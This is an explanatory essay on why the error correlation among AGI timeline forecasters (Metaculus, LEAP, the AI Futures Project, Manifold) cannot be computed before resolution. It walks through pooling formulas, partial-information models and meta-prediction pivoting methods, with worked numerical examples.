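# Estimating how much information AGI forecasters share before any AGI question has resolved

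## What do AGI forecasters share, and why does it matter when forecasts are combined?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely refers to AI that could do most or all of the intellectual work that people do. Researchers, economists, company executives, professional forecasters and amateurs on public websites have all forecast when it will arrive. Getting a single date from these forecasts requires pooling them, for instance by taking an average. Pooling helps most when the forecasters make different mistakes, because dates that are too early then offset dates that are too late. It does little to correct a mistake they all make. AGI forecasters read many of the same reports and often reason in similar ways, so how useful a pooled date is depends heavily on how much their mistakes have in common.

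### Kinds of AGI forecast

Forecasting platforms take predictions from anyone who registers and publish a running estimate. In *When will the first general AI system be devised*, Barnett (2020) asked Metaculus users for the date of the first system to meet a list of conditions, including skill with a robot. By October 2025 about 1,800 people had answered, and their combined estimate was October 2033.

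Expert panels repeatedly question the same selected people. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), for example, surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others every month, along with "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on earlier forecasting questions. Assuming most of the panel will agree this century that AGI exists, the median expert in spring 2026 expected that agreement by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

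Survey respondents usually answer only once. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential risk gave a median of 2033 for AI that could automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. People who think AGI is distant have less reason to attend such a summit, so the sample probably skews toward early forecasts.

Modelling groups derive dates from explicit assumptions about computing power, research speed and automation. The best-known is the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. At that point, a company would rather rely wholly on AI researchers than on the world's best human team working without AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than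 top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

These dates run from 2027 to 2050, but they are forecasts of different things. The Metaculus conditions involve robotics, unlike the AI Futures Project's milestones, and LEAP's definition includes a ceiling on running costs. Metaculus itself has more than one definition, since Anthony (2020) opened a separate question on "weakly general" AI seven months before Barnett's. Wording alone can move the answer by decades. In a 2023 survey, thousands of AI researchers put a 50% chance on machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but on all occupations becoming fully automatable only by 2116.

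*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists half a dozen events that people may mean when they talk about AI "timelines", from the first system with some particular ability to the moment when human decisions stop mattering. Some prominent people don't state a definition. In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, both suggested that AGI was already here, and AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a test for it. Two forecasters can therefore give dates twenty years apart and both be right, so their errors can't be compared until their forecasts refer to the same event.

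### Overlap, ignorance and bias

Information overlap is the evidence that two forecasts share. For example, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated in an autumn 2026 report that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as the historical rate. Lifland and colleagues name that report as the biggest source of their new dates, and Mowshowitz describes many other people revising their timelines in response to it. Any two of those revised forecasts share at least METR's estimate. Some of the overlap is older, since *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains that METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks AI can complete also anchored the original AI Futures Model.

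Error correlation measures how much two forecasters miss the true answer in the same direction and by similar amounts. It runs from −1 to 1. At 1, whenever one forecaster is ten years too early, so is the other. At 0, one forecaster's error doesn't help predict the other's, and below 0 one tends to be late when the other is early. Forecasts of nearer events show what a positive correlation can look like. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions about AI over the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the general public had all expected slower progress than occurred.

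Forecasters can err together for at least two reasons besides using the same evidence, so a common miss of that sort does not prove that they all used the same evidence.

One thing AGI forecasters share is ignorance. Facts that none of them knows make them all err together, even if they share no evidence. Nobody in late 2026 knows, for example, whether governments or AI companies will deliberately slow the development of the most advanced systems. If they do, AGI will come later than it otherwise would, and every forecaster who expected no slowdown will have given too early a date. Anyone who gives an unconditional date has to guess whether a slowdown will happen, but Lifland and colleagues avoid this by forecasting only for the case in which no substantial slowdown occurs.

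Forecasters can also share a bias, a mistake of method or outlook that shifts all their forecasts the same way. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, identifies a possible example. The AI Futures Model, and in Tadepalli's view much of the AI safety community, treats the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats experts at everything as just another research milestone. People who expect AGI later often reply that this step needs data from outside AI research, which may be slow to collect. METR's report covers the automation of AI research and doesn't bear on this dispute. If it is wrong to treat the step as just another milestone, everyone who does so will forecast too early, however varied their other evidence. Tadepalli finds the data bottleneck plausible but doesn't claim to have settled the matter, so for now this is only a possible bias.

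Shared information is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for correlated errors. Tadepalli studied the same METR report as Lifland and colleagues but reached the opposite view about superintelligence in 2027. Mowshowitz, who also drew on it, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. People can weigh the same document very differently, and their errors may then diverge. A good source makes everyone who reads it more accurate, but it becomes a problem when someone combining their forecasts counts it once per reader.

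We can't tell from close agreement alone which of these causes produced it. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, experts gave a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would match that of a "technology of the century" such as electricity, and superforecasters gave 34%. This match is reassuring if the two groups used separate evidence, but much less so if they relied on the same few reports.

### What correlation does to an average

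A short formula captures the effect on a pooled forecast. Suppose n forecasters each have an error variance of s², meaning that the square of a forecaster's miss averages s², and suppose that any two of them have an error correlation of r. The variance of the error in their simple average is then

s²[1 + (n − 1)r] / n

The formula comes from squaring the average error. Expanding the square gives n terms in which a forecaster's error is multiplied by itself, each averaging s², and n(n − 1) terms in which it is multiplied by another forecaster's error, each averaging rs². Adding these terms and dividing by n² gives the formula. Errors are measured from the true answer, so a bias shared by the whole group raises both s² and r. If some pairs of forecasters are more alike than others, r is the average over all pairs.

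If the errors of ten forecasters each have a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 8 years and are uncorrelated, the error of their average forecast has a standard deviation of 2.5 years. If the correlation r is 0.6, the standard deviation is 6.4 years, only 1.6 years less than for a single forecaster. The table gives results for other correlations and for a hundred forecasters. Its last column gives the number of independent forecasters whose average would be as accurate as that of the ten.

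| Error correlation r | Error of the average, 10 forecasters (years) | Error of the average, 100 forecasters (years) | Independent forecasters that the 10 are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 0.4 | 5.4 | 5.1 | 2.2 |
| 0.6 | 6.4 | 6.2 | 1.6 |
| 0.8 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 1 |

Even a modest correlation between forecasters' errors removes most of the benefit of averaging many forecasts. At r = 0.2, the average of ten forecasts is only as accurate as the average of fewer than four independent ones. Once r is substantial, adding forecasters hardly helps, because the error variance of the average can't fall below rs². At r = 0.6, this minimum corresponds to a standard deviation of 6.2 years, and a hundred forecasters are already very close to it.

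METR's central estimate was a doubling of the pace of progress, but by Lifland and colleagues' account METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 times to 3 times. If ten forecasters all build on the doubling and the true figure is 1.3, their dates will all tend to be too early, and averaging them will not remove the shared error. A reader who counts the ten forecasts as independent evidence counts the same estimate ten times, and so gives it ten times the weight of an eleventh forecast based on different data.

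Methods within a single publication can also share information. Lifland and colleagues compare several methods, whose central dates for a superhuman AI researcher run from February 2027 to mid-2028. One method keeps only the runs of their model that match METR's estimate for Anthropic. Another extrapolates a chart Anthropic released showing how much of its research and development AI has automated. Although the calculations differ, both depend on figures about Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated methods would be.

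Correlation is also hard to see in the forecasts themselves, because a shared error shifts them all together without spreading them apart. With a standard deviation of 8 years and r = 0.6, the ten forecasts would typically scatter around their own average by only about 5 years. An analyst who took that scatter as the measure of individual error, and assumed independence, would put the uncertainty of the average at 1.6 years, a quarter of the true 6.4.

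How much anyone can do about this depends on the cause. *Combining Overlapping Information*, a paper in the journal *Management Science*, considers a decision maker who believes experts' opinions are dependent because the experts share information. It covers both bell-curve uncertainty and yes-or-no outcomes. In a simple invented case, each of ten forecasters averages ten equally reliable pieces of evidence, six common to all of them and four private. Their errors then have a correlation of exactly 0.6, the fraction of each forecaster's evidence that is shared. The group holds 46 distinct pieces of evidence, yet a plain average of its forecasts is only as accurate as an equal-weight average of 16 distinct pieces, because each shared piece is counted ten times and each private piece once. Someone who could see all 46 and weight them equally would cut the error from 6.4 years to 3.7.

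That reweighting helps only because the correlation came from overlapping evidence. If shared ignorance had produced the same 0.6, reweighting would not help, because the missing fact is not in anyone's evidence. If the cause were a shared bias, the remedy would be to move every date in the same direction, provided someone knew which direction. So with only an estimate of r, even a good one, a user of AGI forecasts would know how much to widen the uncertainty but not how to improve the forecast.

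Nobody has such an estimate for AGI, since the event has not happened. Researchers can instead look for a proxy, a quantity they can observe now that stands in for the error correlation. The forecasts themselves may provide one, as may meta-predictions, in which forecasters estimate what others will say on average. Intermediate questions, such as those about benchmark scores, resolve sooner and let researchers measure the errors of both human and AI forecasters. A source graph links each forecast to the data, models and people it draws on. It can also reveal deference, where someone adopts another person's forecast instead of judging the evidence. Researchers can also see who revises together after common shocks, which are public events such as model releases that reach many forecasters at once, and they can ask forecasters what they relied on. Source graphs and forecasters' own accounts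 mainly provide evidence of overlap, whereas errors on resolved questions reflect a combination of overlap, ignorance and bias.

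## Why can the correlation of their errors not be computed?

Analysts normally compute an error correlation from a track record. Two people forecast the same series of questions, the questions resolve, and each forecast minus the right answer gives an error. If a and b are the two people's errors on one question, and Σ means a sum over all the questions, the correlation is

r = Σ(a × b) / √(Σa² × Σb²)

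Many textbooks first subtract each person's average error, but that would remove any bias the two share.

Suppose one forecaster misses four dates by +3, −1, +2 and −2 years, where plus means too late, and another misses the same dates by +2, −2, +1 and +1. Multiplying the two errors for each date gives 6, 2, 2 and −2, which add up to 8. The squared errors add up to 18 for the first forecaster and 10 for the second, so the correlation r is 8 divided by the square root of 180, or about 0.6.

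The formula can't measure how strongly two people's errors are correlated from a single question, because it gives 1 if both err on the same side and −1 if they err on opposite sides, however large or small the misses. The first question alone gives 6/√(9 × 4) = 1, and the fourth alone gives −1. Even thirty unrelated questions give only a rough estimate. If the true correlation is 0.6 and errors follow a bell curve, the estimate will usually fall between 0.3 and 0.8.

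### Where the AGI questions stand

AGI forecasters have made thousands of forecasts, but the main AGI questions have not yet supplied a date to check them against.

Anthony's Metaculus question on "weakly general" AI was still open in late October 2026, with about 1,800 forecasters and a median forecast of 3 September 2027. It requires a single system to score in the top quarter on SAT mathematics from images of the exam pages, and to explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play. The system must also pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation, of the type that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest. A separate Metaculus question about the medal, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), closed in March 2025 with the result "Ambiguous".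 A question can therefore close without an answer that forecasts can be compared with to compute their errors.

An open question provides a little information. After 1,645 people had answered, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) showed a median of 7 February 2027 and a 25% chance of a date before 20 November 2025. The question was still open eleven months after that date, so the crowd had put a quarter of its probability on dates that were too early. The median's error remains unknown, because an open question sets only a lower bound on the answer.

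Barnett's question on "general" AI was still open in early December 2026, when about 1,900 people had answered it and the estimate was 15 April 2030. Besides the robotics condition, its rule includes a two-hour Turing test that allows text, images and audio, and in which the judges do their best to expose the machine. Even a clear resolution might not settle whether AGI has arrived. In the tiny Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders gave a 76% chance that the conditions were too weak for the market's creator to call the winning system AGI.

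Both Metaculus medians moved a long way in 2026, before either question had resolved. The median on Anthony's question fell by nearly ten months between June and October, from 23 June 2028. The median on Barnett's fell by almost three years between June and December, from February 2033. These revisions don't measure error, because nobody can tell whether the crowd moved closer to the truth until the questions resolve.

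Manifold, where traders bet play money, has several AGI markets with different rules. One of them, *AGI When?*, resolves to the year in which an AI can pass a high-quality adversarial Turing test. In May 2026 it was open and its criteria were still a draft. Its last option, 2049, also covers every later year, so a true date of 2070 would be recorded as 2049.

Manifold has a series of yes-or-no markets on whether AGI will arrive before successive deadlines. *Will we get AGI before 2027?* stood at 3% in May 2026. AGI here means a system that can in theory do any intellectual task a person can. According to a notice on *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, the creator of the series deleted their account, so the moderators had to work out how to resolve it. In November 2025 they tied the 2027 market to another Manifold market, on the specific year of AGI. People who traded before and after that decision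 may have been forecasting slightly different events.

The deadline for the 2027 market is weeks away, and a "no" resolution would allow some scoring. A trader who gave 3% would have missed by 3 percentage points, and one who gave 30% by 30. But everyone who gave AGI any chance would have erred in the same direction, so the formula would return a correlation of 1 for every pair of traders. The errors of people who expect AGI in 2030 or 2050 would also still be unknown.

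LEAP's question depends on a vote. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists for the probability that more than half of LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and for the year if that happens. The system must be commercially available and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, judged by 2025 human performance. Running it may cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100. If agreement comes, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. A footnote to the same results describes the milestone as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks, which is a higher bar than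 the 90th percentile.

Forecasting a panel's verdict differs from forecasting the event. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal gave an example from another LEAP question, on whether AI progress by 2030 would be "rapid". Suppose someone thinks rapid progress is 23% likely, and expects the panel to declare it 90% of the time if it happens and 20% of the time if it doesn't. That person should put the chance of a "rapid" verdict at 36%. Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that researchers can score a forecast of the panel's verdict, and that the panel as a whole deserves more trust than any one expert. Both points are reasonable, but the AGI question still has this problem. If panelists turn out to be slow to accept that AGI exists, forecasters who judged the technology well but overlooked that caution will all seem to have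 predicted AGI too early, and their errors will be correlated because they misjudged the panel.

### What the spread between forecasts shows

Without a true date, an analyst has only the forecasts. Each can be written as a sum of three parts:

forecast = truth + shared error + individual error

The truth is the date on which the event will happen. The shared error is the same for everyone in the group, whatever its cause. Individual errors are unrelated to the shared error and to one another. If the shared error has an average square of C and the individual errors have an average square of U, then a forecaster's whole error has an average square of C + U, and the correlation between two forecasters is

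r = C / (C + U)

Subtracting one forecast from another cancels the truth and the shared error, because both forecasts contain them in full, and leaves only the difference between the two individual errors. Adding ten years to everyone's error doesn't change the gaps between forecasts, so it doesn't change anything calculated from those gaps, including the standard deviation. An analyst can therefore learn U from the spread of forecasts, but not C.

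The average forecast does not help either, because it combines the true date with the forecasters' shared error. A true date of 2032 with no shared error gives the same forecasts as a true date of 2042 with everyone ten years too early. Adding forecasters would give a more precise estimate of the sum, but separating its two parts would require knowing when AGI will arrive.

Three forecasts of 2031, 2032 and 2033 would have an average of 2032 and a standard deviation of 1 year. They could come from forecasters whose errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 1 year. In that case, the correlation is 0 and the average has a typical error of 0.6 years, so a reader could be fairly confident of a date between 2031 and 2033.

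The same three dates could equally have arisen in a world with those same individual errors plus a shared error with a standard deviation of 10 years. C is then 100 and U is 1, so the correlation is 100/101, or 0.99. The average is typically wrong by 10 years, and a date in the late 2040s would be no great surprise. Since the gaps between the dates are just as likely in both worlds, someone who began by thinking the two worlds equally probable would have no reason to change their mind after seeing them. Many worlds in between fit as well:

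| Standard deviation of the shared error (years) | Standard deviation of the forecasts (years) | Error correlation | Typical error of the average (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.90 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.99 | 10.0 |

Each year that passes without AGI rules out some possible forecast errors. If AGI has not arrived by December 2026, an average forecast of 2032 can be at most about five years too late, but it could still be too early by any amount.

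### What one resolution would teach

Suppose the event in the example happens in 2040, eight years later than the average forecast. Individual errors would typically explain only 0.6 years of that gap, so nearly all of the error was shared. People would learn which way the group had erred and who came closest, and they could look for the assumption that was wrong.

The outcome of one AGI question would not show how large the group's shared errors usually are, and the correlation depends on that size. If the shared error were eight years, that would be a single draw from the range of shared errors the group might have made. Assuming that range is a bell curve centred on zero, the standard 95% confidence interval for its standard deviation runs from 3.6 to about 255 years. A shared error near zero would be equally hard to interpret, since an error with a standard deviation of 10 years still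 falls within one year of zero about 8% of the time.

Several resolved AGI questions would help less than the same number of independent ones. A long halt to AI development would delay the conditions on both Metaculus questions and the LEAP vote, so the three results would be closer to one independent observation than to three.

### Why different definitions make it harder

The subtraction works only if both forecasters are predicting the same event. If they aren't, the gap between their dates also includes the time between the two events, and the spread no longer cleanly measures even individual error. In late October 2026 the median on Barnett's question was 8 November 2030, about three years later than on Anthony's. Part of that gap comes from the harder conditions in Barnett's question rather than from forecasting error.

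The gap between LEAP and Metaculus is larger. LEAP's superforecasters gave a median of 2047 in spring 2026, while in June the Metaculus crowd expected "general AI" in 2033. LEAP's cost limit, its coverage of every non-physical occupation and its reliance on a vote might all make its date later, and the two groups might also disagree about AI. The dates alone don't show how much each of these contributes to the gap.

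Prediction markets add another kind of event, the announcement of AGI. According to The Information, traders on Kalshi and Polymarket put the chance that OpenAI would announce AGI in the following year at 11% to 15%, while Manifold traders were evenly split on whether AGI would arrive before or after 2036. These figures are compatible because a company can announce AGI without having built it, or build it without announcing it.

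Giving two crowds the same resolution rule removes this problem, and one Manifold market copies the rule of Barnett's question. In April 2026 that market showed an expected year of 2036, which is a probability-weighted mean. Metaculus reports a median, and a small chance of very late dates raises a mean much more than a median. A trader on Manifold's *AGI When?* once noticed that the page displayed 2031 even though prices implied a 62% chance of 2029 or earlier. An analyst would need both crowds' full probability distributions to compare them.

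### What a proxy has to assume

If forecasters use a common definition of AGI, the spread of their forecasts gives U. The correlation also depends on C, which has to be estimated from a proxy, on the assumption that what the proxy measures carries over to AGI. Someone who uses errors on benchmark questions assumes that forecasters' errors about AGI will be about as correlated as their errors about next year's scores. That could fail if, for example, the main obstacle to AGI has no effect on benchmarks. Someone who counts shared sources has to assume how much error each source causes, and how much more comes from ignorance and bias.

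Forecasters' stated uncertainty could also be used to estimate the correlation r, if it matches the size of their actual errors. The formula for r can be rewritten as 1 − U/s², where s² = C + U is the error variance of a single forecaster. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the white paper on LEAP, attributes about half of the total variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between them and about half to each expert's own uncertainty, so the two are about equal. If experts' errors are as large as their stated uncertainty implies, s² is about equal to U and the correlation is about 0. If their errors are typically twice as large, s² is about four times U and the correlation is about 0.75. The forecasts are identical in both cases, so only resolved questions could show which assumption is closer to the truth.

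## What can be inferred from forecasts and from guesses about other forecasters?

Before an outcome is known, researchers can estimate how much information forecasters share in two ways. They can compare the same people's forecasts across several questions, or ask each person for both a forecast and a guess about the other forecasters' forecasts (a meta-prediction). Neither method solves the problem that very different shared errors can produce identical forecasts. Both rely on assumptions about how people use evidence in place of the missing outcome, and AGI forecasters may not satisfy those assumptions.

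A coin puzzle in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) shows why forecasts on one question are not enough to work out how much information forecasters share. Someone draws a coin at random from a basket holding a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Anyone who sees the coin flipped once and land heads should put the chance that it is two-headed at 2/3. If two forecasters saw the same flip, the best pooled forecast is also 2/3, but if they saw separate flips of the coin and both landed heads, it is 4/5. An analyst who has only the two forecasts can't tell which pooled answer is right.

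### Overlap as covariance

*Partial Information Framework* (Satopää, Jensen and colleagues, 2015) sets out the general form of a framework that attributes all disagreement between forecasters to differences in the evidence they use. Everyone starts from a common prior, meaning the same beliefs about the outcome before seeing evidence specific to it. Each person then uses some of that evidence and reports the average outcome it implies. Forecasts made this way are calibrated. For example, across all the occasions when someone forecasts 10, the outcomes average 10.

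We can model the outcome as the sum of many independent pieces, some positive and some negative. A forecaster who sees none of the pieces always reports the prior, so their forecasts have zero variance, while one who sees every piece always reports the outcome itself, so their forecasts vary as much as the outcome does. The variance of a person's forecasts therefore measures how much that person knows. Two people's forecasts vary together only to the extent that they see the same pieces, so the covariance of their forecasts (the average product of their departures from the prior) measures how much information they share.

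Calibration also links the forecasts to the outcome. If X is a forecast and Y the outcome, then

Cov(X, Y) = Var(X)

This holds because, across all the occasions on which someone gives the same forecast, the outcomes average to that forecast. Multiplying each forecast by its outcome and averaging therefore gives the same result as averaging the squared forecasts. Forecasts and outcomes also have the same mean, so the covariance on the left equals the variance on the right. An analyst can calculate that variance without knowing any outcomes.

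The error covariance follows in two lines. The errors of forecasters i and j are Xi − Y and Xj − Y, so their covariance is

Cov(Xi, Xj) − Cov(Xi, Y) − Cov(Xj, Y) + Var(Y)

= Cov(Xi, Xj) − Var(Xi) − Var(Xj) + Var(Y)

By the same steps, the variance of one forecaster's error is Var(Y) − Var(X), the part of the outcome that the person doesn't know.

Setting Var(Y) to 1 turns the other quantities into shares of the total information. If two forecasters each hold 0.3 of the information and share none of it, their forecasts have a covariance of zero. Their errors, however, have a covariance of 0 − 0.3 − 0.3 + 1 = 0.4 and a variance of 0.7 each. The error correlation is therefore 0.4/0.7, or 0.57, and it comes entirely from the 0.4 of the information that neither forecaster has.

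| Information each forecaster holds | Error correlation if they share none of it | If they share half | If they share all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |

When forecasters know little, their errors are highly correlated whatever they have read. As they learn more, the correlation depends more on how much their information overlaps. In the bottom row, two people who each hold a separate half of the information know everything between them, and their errors are uncorrelated.

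The formula 1 − U/s² also gives 0.57 for two forecasters with 0.3 each and no overlap, since U is 0.3 and s² is 0.7. This value of s² assumes that forecasters are calibrated and that the analyst knows Var(Y).

### Estimating the overlap

A single question yields only one forecast per person, which is too little to estimate a covariance, so Satopää and colleagues assume that everyone forecasts at least two related questions. Their own applications used 20 or more. They first convert the probabilities to a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%, then arrange them in a table with a row for each question and a column for each person. The covariance between two columns gives a rough estimate of how much information those two people share.

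Rough estimates can contradict one another, as when two people are each estimated to hold 0.8 of the information but share none of it. An algorithm makes the smallest changes that turn the estimates into a possible division of the information. It also limits how much small errors in the estimates can grow when an analyst uses them to weight the forecasts. To choose that limit, Satopää and colleagues treat each forecaster in turn as the unknown outcome and check how well the other forecasters predict that person's forecasts.

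Satopää and colleagues tested the method on forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a large tournament on international politics, using the 100 most active forecasters in its second year. They pooled the forecasts without using outcomes, then used the outcomes to score the result. Compared with averaging on a log-odds scale, the best of the standard averages, the method cut the error by about 2% for forecasts made 90 to 120 days before a question was due to resolve. The reduction was 17% at 60 to 90 days and 21% at 30 to 60 days. They suggest that far from resolution the group had little useful information to combine and was probably less well calibrated. If they are right, the method is unlikely to help much with AGI forecasts, most of which look years ahead.

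The estimates also matched what the organisers knew about who worked with whom. Superforecasters, whom the project had picked for their first-year accuracy, held an average of 0.80 of the information. Members of ordinary teams held 0.50, and people working alone held 0.47. Among the five most active forecasters, the two on the same team had a relatively high overlap.

In a separate study, 416 students guessed the weights of 20 people from photographs. Everyone saw the same pictures, and the estimated differences in information were much smaller than in the tournament. Pooling by estimated overlap still beat the average and the median in groups of more than ten, but it did worse in groups of ten.

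Those students could differ only in what they noticed in a photograph. Information in this framework means the evidence that people use, so two people who read the same document but rely on different parts of it count as sharing little information. Tadepalli and the AI Futures Project disagreed about superintelligence after reading the same METR report, so their forecasts might show a low covariance, while a graph of their sources would show a large overlap.

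A more serious weakness is that variance measures knowledge only if forecasters are calibrated. Someone who gives 2% and 98% at random would look very well informed. The superforecasters' record suggests that their boldness was justified, but checking this requires outcomes.

### What a guess about others reveals

An analyst who puts more weight on a forecast puts more weight on both the shared and the private information in it. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) treats this as a general obstacle to pooling, because analysts can't separate the two using the forecasts alone. An older approach, in *Eliminating Public Knowledge Biases in Small Group Predictions*, separates them by having people trade in a market and then play a coordination game that reveals what they all know. Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared*, need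 only one question beyond the forecast itself, which asks each person to estimate the average forecast that everyone else will give.

In their model, forecasters all have the same shared information, which on its own points to a value s. Each also has a private signal t, an unbiased but noisy reading of the truth. A forecaster combines the two according to their reliability:

x = (1 − w)s + wt

The weight w is the private information's share of the total information. If the shared information is worth seven observations and the private signal is worth three, w is 0.3.

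To guess the others' average, a forecaster applies the same formula to them. They too put a weight of 1 − w on s, which the forecaster knows. The rest depends on private signals that the forecaster hasn't seen. Because those signals are unbiased readings of the truth, the best guess at their average is the forecaster's own best guess at the truth, which is x. The meta-prediction z is therefore

z = (1 − w)s + wx

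On a graph of meta-predictions against forecasts, the points lie on a straight line whose slope is w.

Suppose a group's shared information points to AGI in 2035, and its members put a weight of 0.3 on their private information. A member who forecasts 2030 expects the others to average 0.7 × 2035 + 0.3 × 2030, or 2033.5. A member who forecasts 2045 expects an average of 2038. Their forecasts are 15 years apart and their meta-predictions 4.5 years apart, so dividing 4.5 by 15 recovers the weight of 0.3. The line relating meta-predictions to forecasts also reveals the shared date, because only a member who forecasts 2035 expects the others' average to equal their own forecast.

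The slope w determines the correlation between two forecasters' errors. Let the shared information be worth m observations and each private signal l, with variance in units of one observation's variance. The error two forecasters share has variance m/(m + l)², and each forecaster's total error has variance 1/(m + l). The correlation is the first variance divided by the second, m/(m + l), which equals 1 − w, so a slope of 0.3 implies a correlation of 0.7. In the invented case of ten forecasters with six common and four private pieces of evidence each, the slope would be 0.4 and the correlation 0.6, as before.

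This figure leaves out the ignorance that all forecasters share. In the model, a large enough crowd would collectively know the truth exactly, but the date of AGI also depends on decisions that nobody has made yet. Suppose each forecaster's error in the model has a standard deviation of 8 years, and the correlation between forecasters' errors is 0.7. If unknown future events add a second, independent error that is the same for everyone and also has a standard deviation of 8 years, the correlation rises to 0.85. A slope measured among AGI forecasters would therefore tend to understate the correlation between their errors, even if they reasoned exactly as the model requires.

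### Where the slope misleads

A slope can also hide differences within the group. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, uses a version of the model in which only some people, the "mavens", have private signals. If mavens make up a share p of the crowd and everyone knows it, the slope is p × w. A slope of 0.3 could mean that everyone puts a weight of 0.3 on private information, or that half the crowd puts a weight of 0.6 on it and the other half has no private information. In the second case, the errors of two mavens have a correlation of 0.4, while the errors of two people without private signals have a correlation of 1.

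Cliques are a bigger problem. If 30% of a group have read the same confidential report, know who else has read it, and have no other private evidence, they expect 30% of the group to agree with them exactly and the other 70% to stay at the shared date. The slope is again 0.3, even though the readers' errors are perfectly correlated. People at AI companies who see the same unreleased results could be in this position.

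The formula also depends on what kind of private information people have. Palley and Soll treat every private signal as a reading of the same truth, so a forecaster whose evidence moves them towards a later date should also expect later dates from others. In the partial information framework, private signals can be about unrelated parts of the outcome. For example, one AGI forecaster might know about chip supply and another about pending legislation, and neither could infer anything about the other's evidence from their own.

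*Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of this second kind. The outcome is the sum of one signal that everyone sees and one private signal for each expert, all independent and with an average of zero. An expert asked to predict a colleague's forecast reports the common signal, because the best guess at the colleague's private signal is zero. Subtracting that answer from each forecast isolates the private signals, and adding them to the common signal gives the outcome exactly. Without the extra question, no rule for combining the forecasts can guarantee more than a vanishing improvement on ignoring the experts.

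In that example, an analyst can learn the shared information from one meta-prediction but learns nothing from the slope. Experts all give the same meta-prediction whatever their own forecast, so the slope is zero no matter how much private information they have. Palley and Soll's formula would then give an error correlation of 1, when the right answer for the two forecasters who each held 0.3 of the information and shared none was 0.57. To convert a slope into a correlation, an analyst would need to know which kind of private information AGI forecasters have, and the forecasters probably have some of each.

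### How well the methods do in experiments

Researchers have mostly tested meta-predictions by using them to improve pooled forecasts, a procedure Palley and Soll call pivoting. Shared information pulls the average forecast towards s, and the average meta-prediction even further, so the correction moves the forecast away from the meta-prediction. In a large crowd that fits the model exactly, adding 1/w times the gap between the two averages to the average forecast recovers the truth.

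Suppose the true date is 2055 in the group whose shared information points to 2035. The average forecast is 2041 and the average meta-prediction is 2036.8. Dividing the gap of 4.2 years by 0.3 gives 14 years, and adding that to 2041 gives 2055. An analyst who misjudged w as 0.2 would add 21 years and arrive at 2062. Palley and Soll's "minimal pivot" adds the gap only once, which avoids the need to estimate w and gives 2045.2. Rilling recommends a "neutral pivot" that adds the gap twice, giving 2049.4. Under Rilling's model, this is the largest correction guaranteed to do no worse than the simple average in a large crowd, whatever the values of p and w.

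Rilling compared these corrections and Peker's "surprising overshoot" method on data from 12 experiments. Peker's method uses the share of meta-predictions that exceed the average forecast. If that share is 70%, the pooled answer is the 30th percentile of the forecasts. In the coin experiments, participants saw a shared set of flips and, in some cases, extra flips, then estimated the coin's probability of landing heads. The table gives typical errors (root mean squares) for six of the experiments, in the units of each task.

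| Task | Simple average | Minimal pivot | Neutral pivot | Surprising overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins, everyone has private flips | 7.5 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Coins, some people have private flips | 12.8 | 10.7 | 9.4 | 9.9 |
| Coins, some people share the same extra flips | 9.3 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.1 |
| Calories in pictured food | 419 | 399 | 382 | 403 |
| General knowledge, first of five levels | 0.319 | 0.274 | 0.238 | 0.236 |
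| College basketball, round of 16 | 0.436 | 0.429 | 0.423 | 0.438 |

The minimal pivot cut the error by 29% when the experimenters gave every participant separate private flips, as in the model. When some participants shared the same extra flips, it cut the error by only 8%, which might have been chance. In basketball, the closest of these tasks to real forecasting, the gain was about 2%. Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, tested minimal pivoting on a wider collection of 14 datasets and found that it did very well on some but not consistently across all of them.

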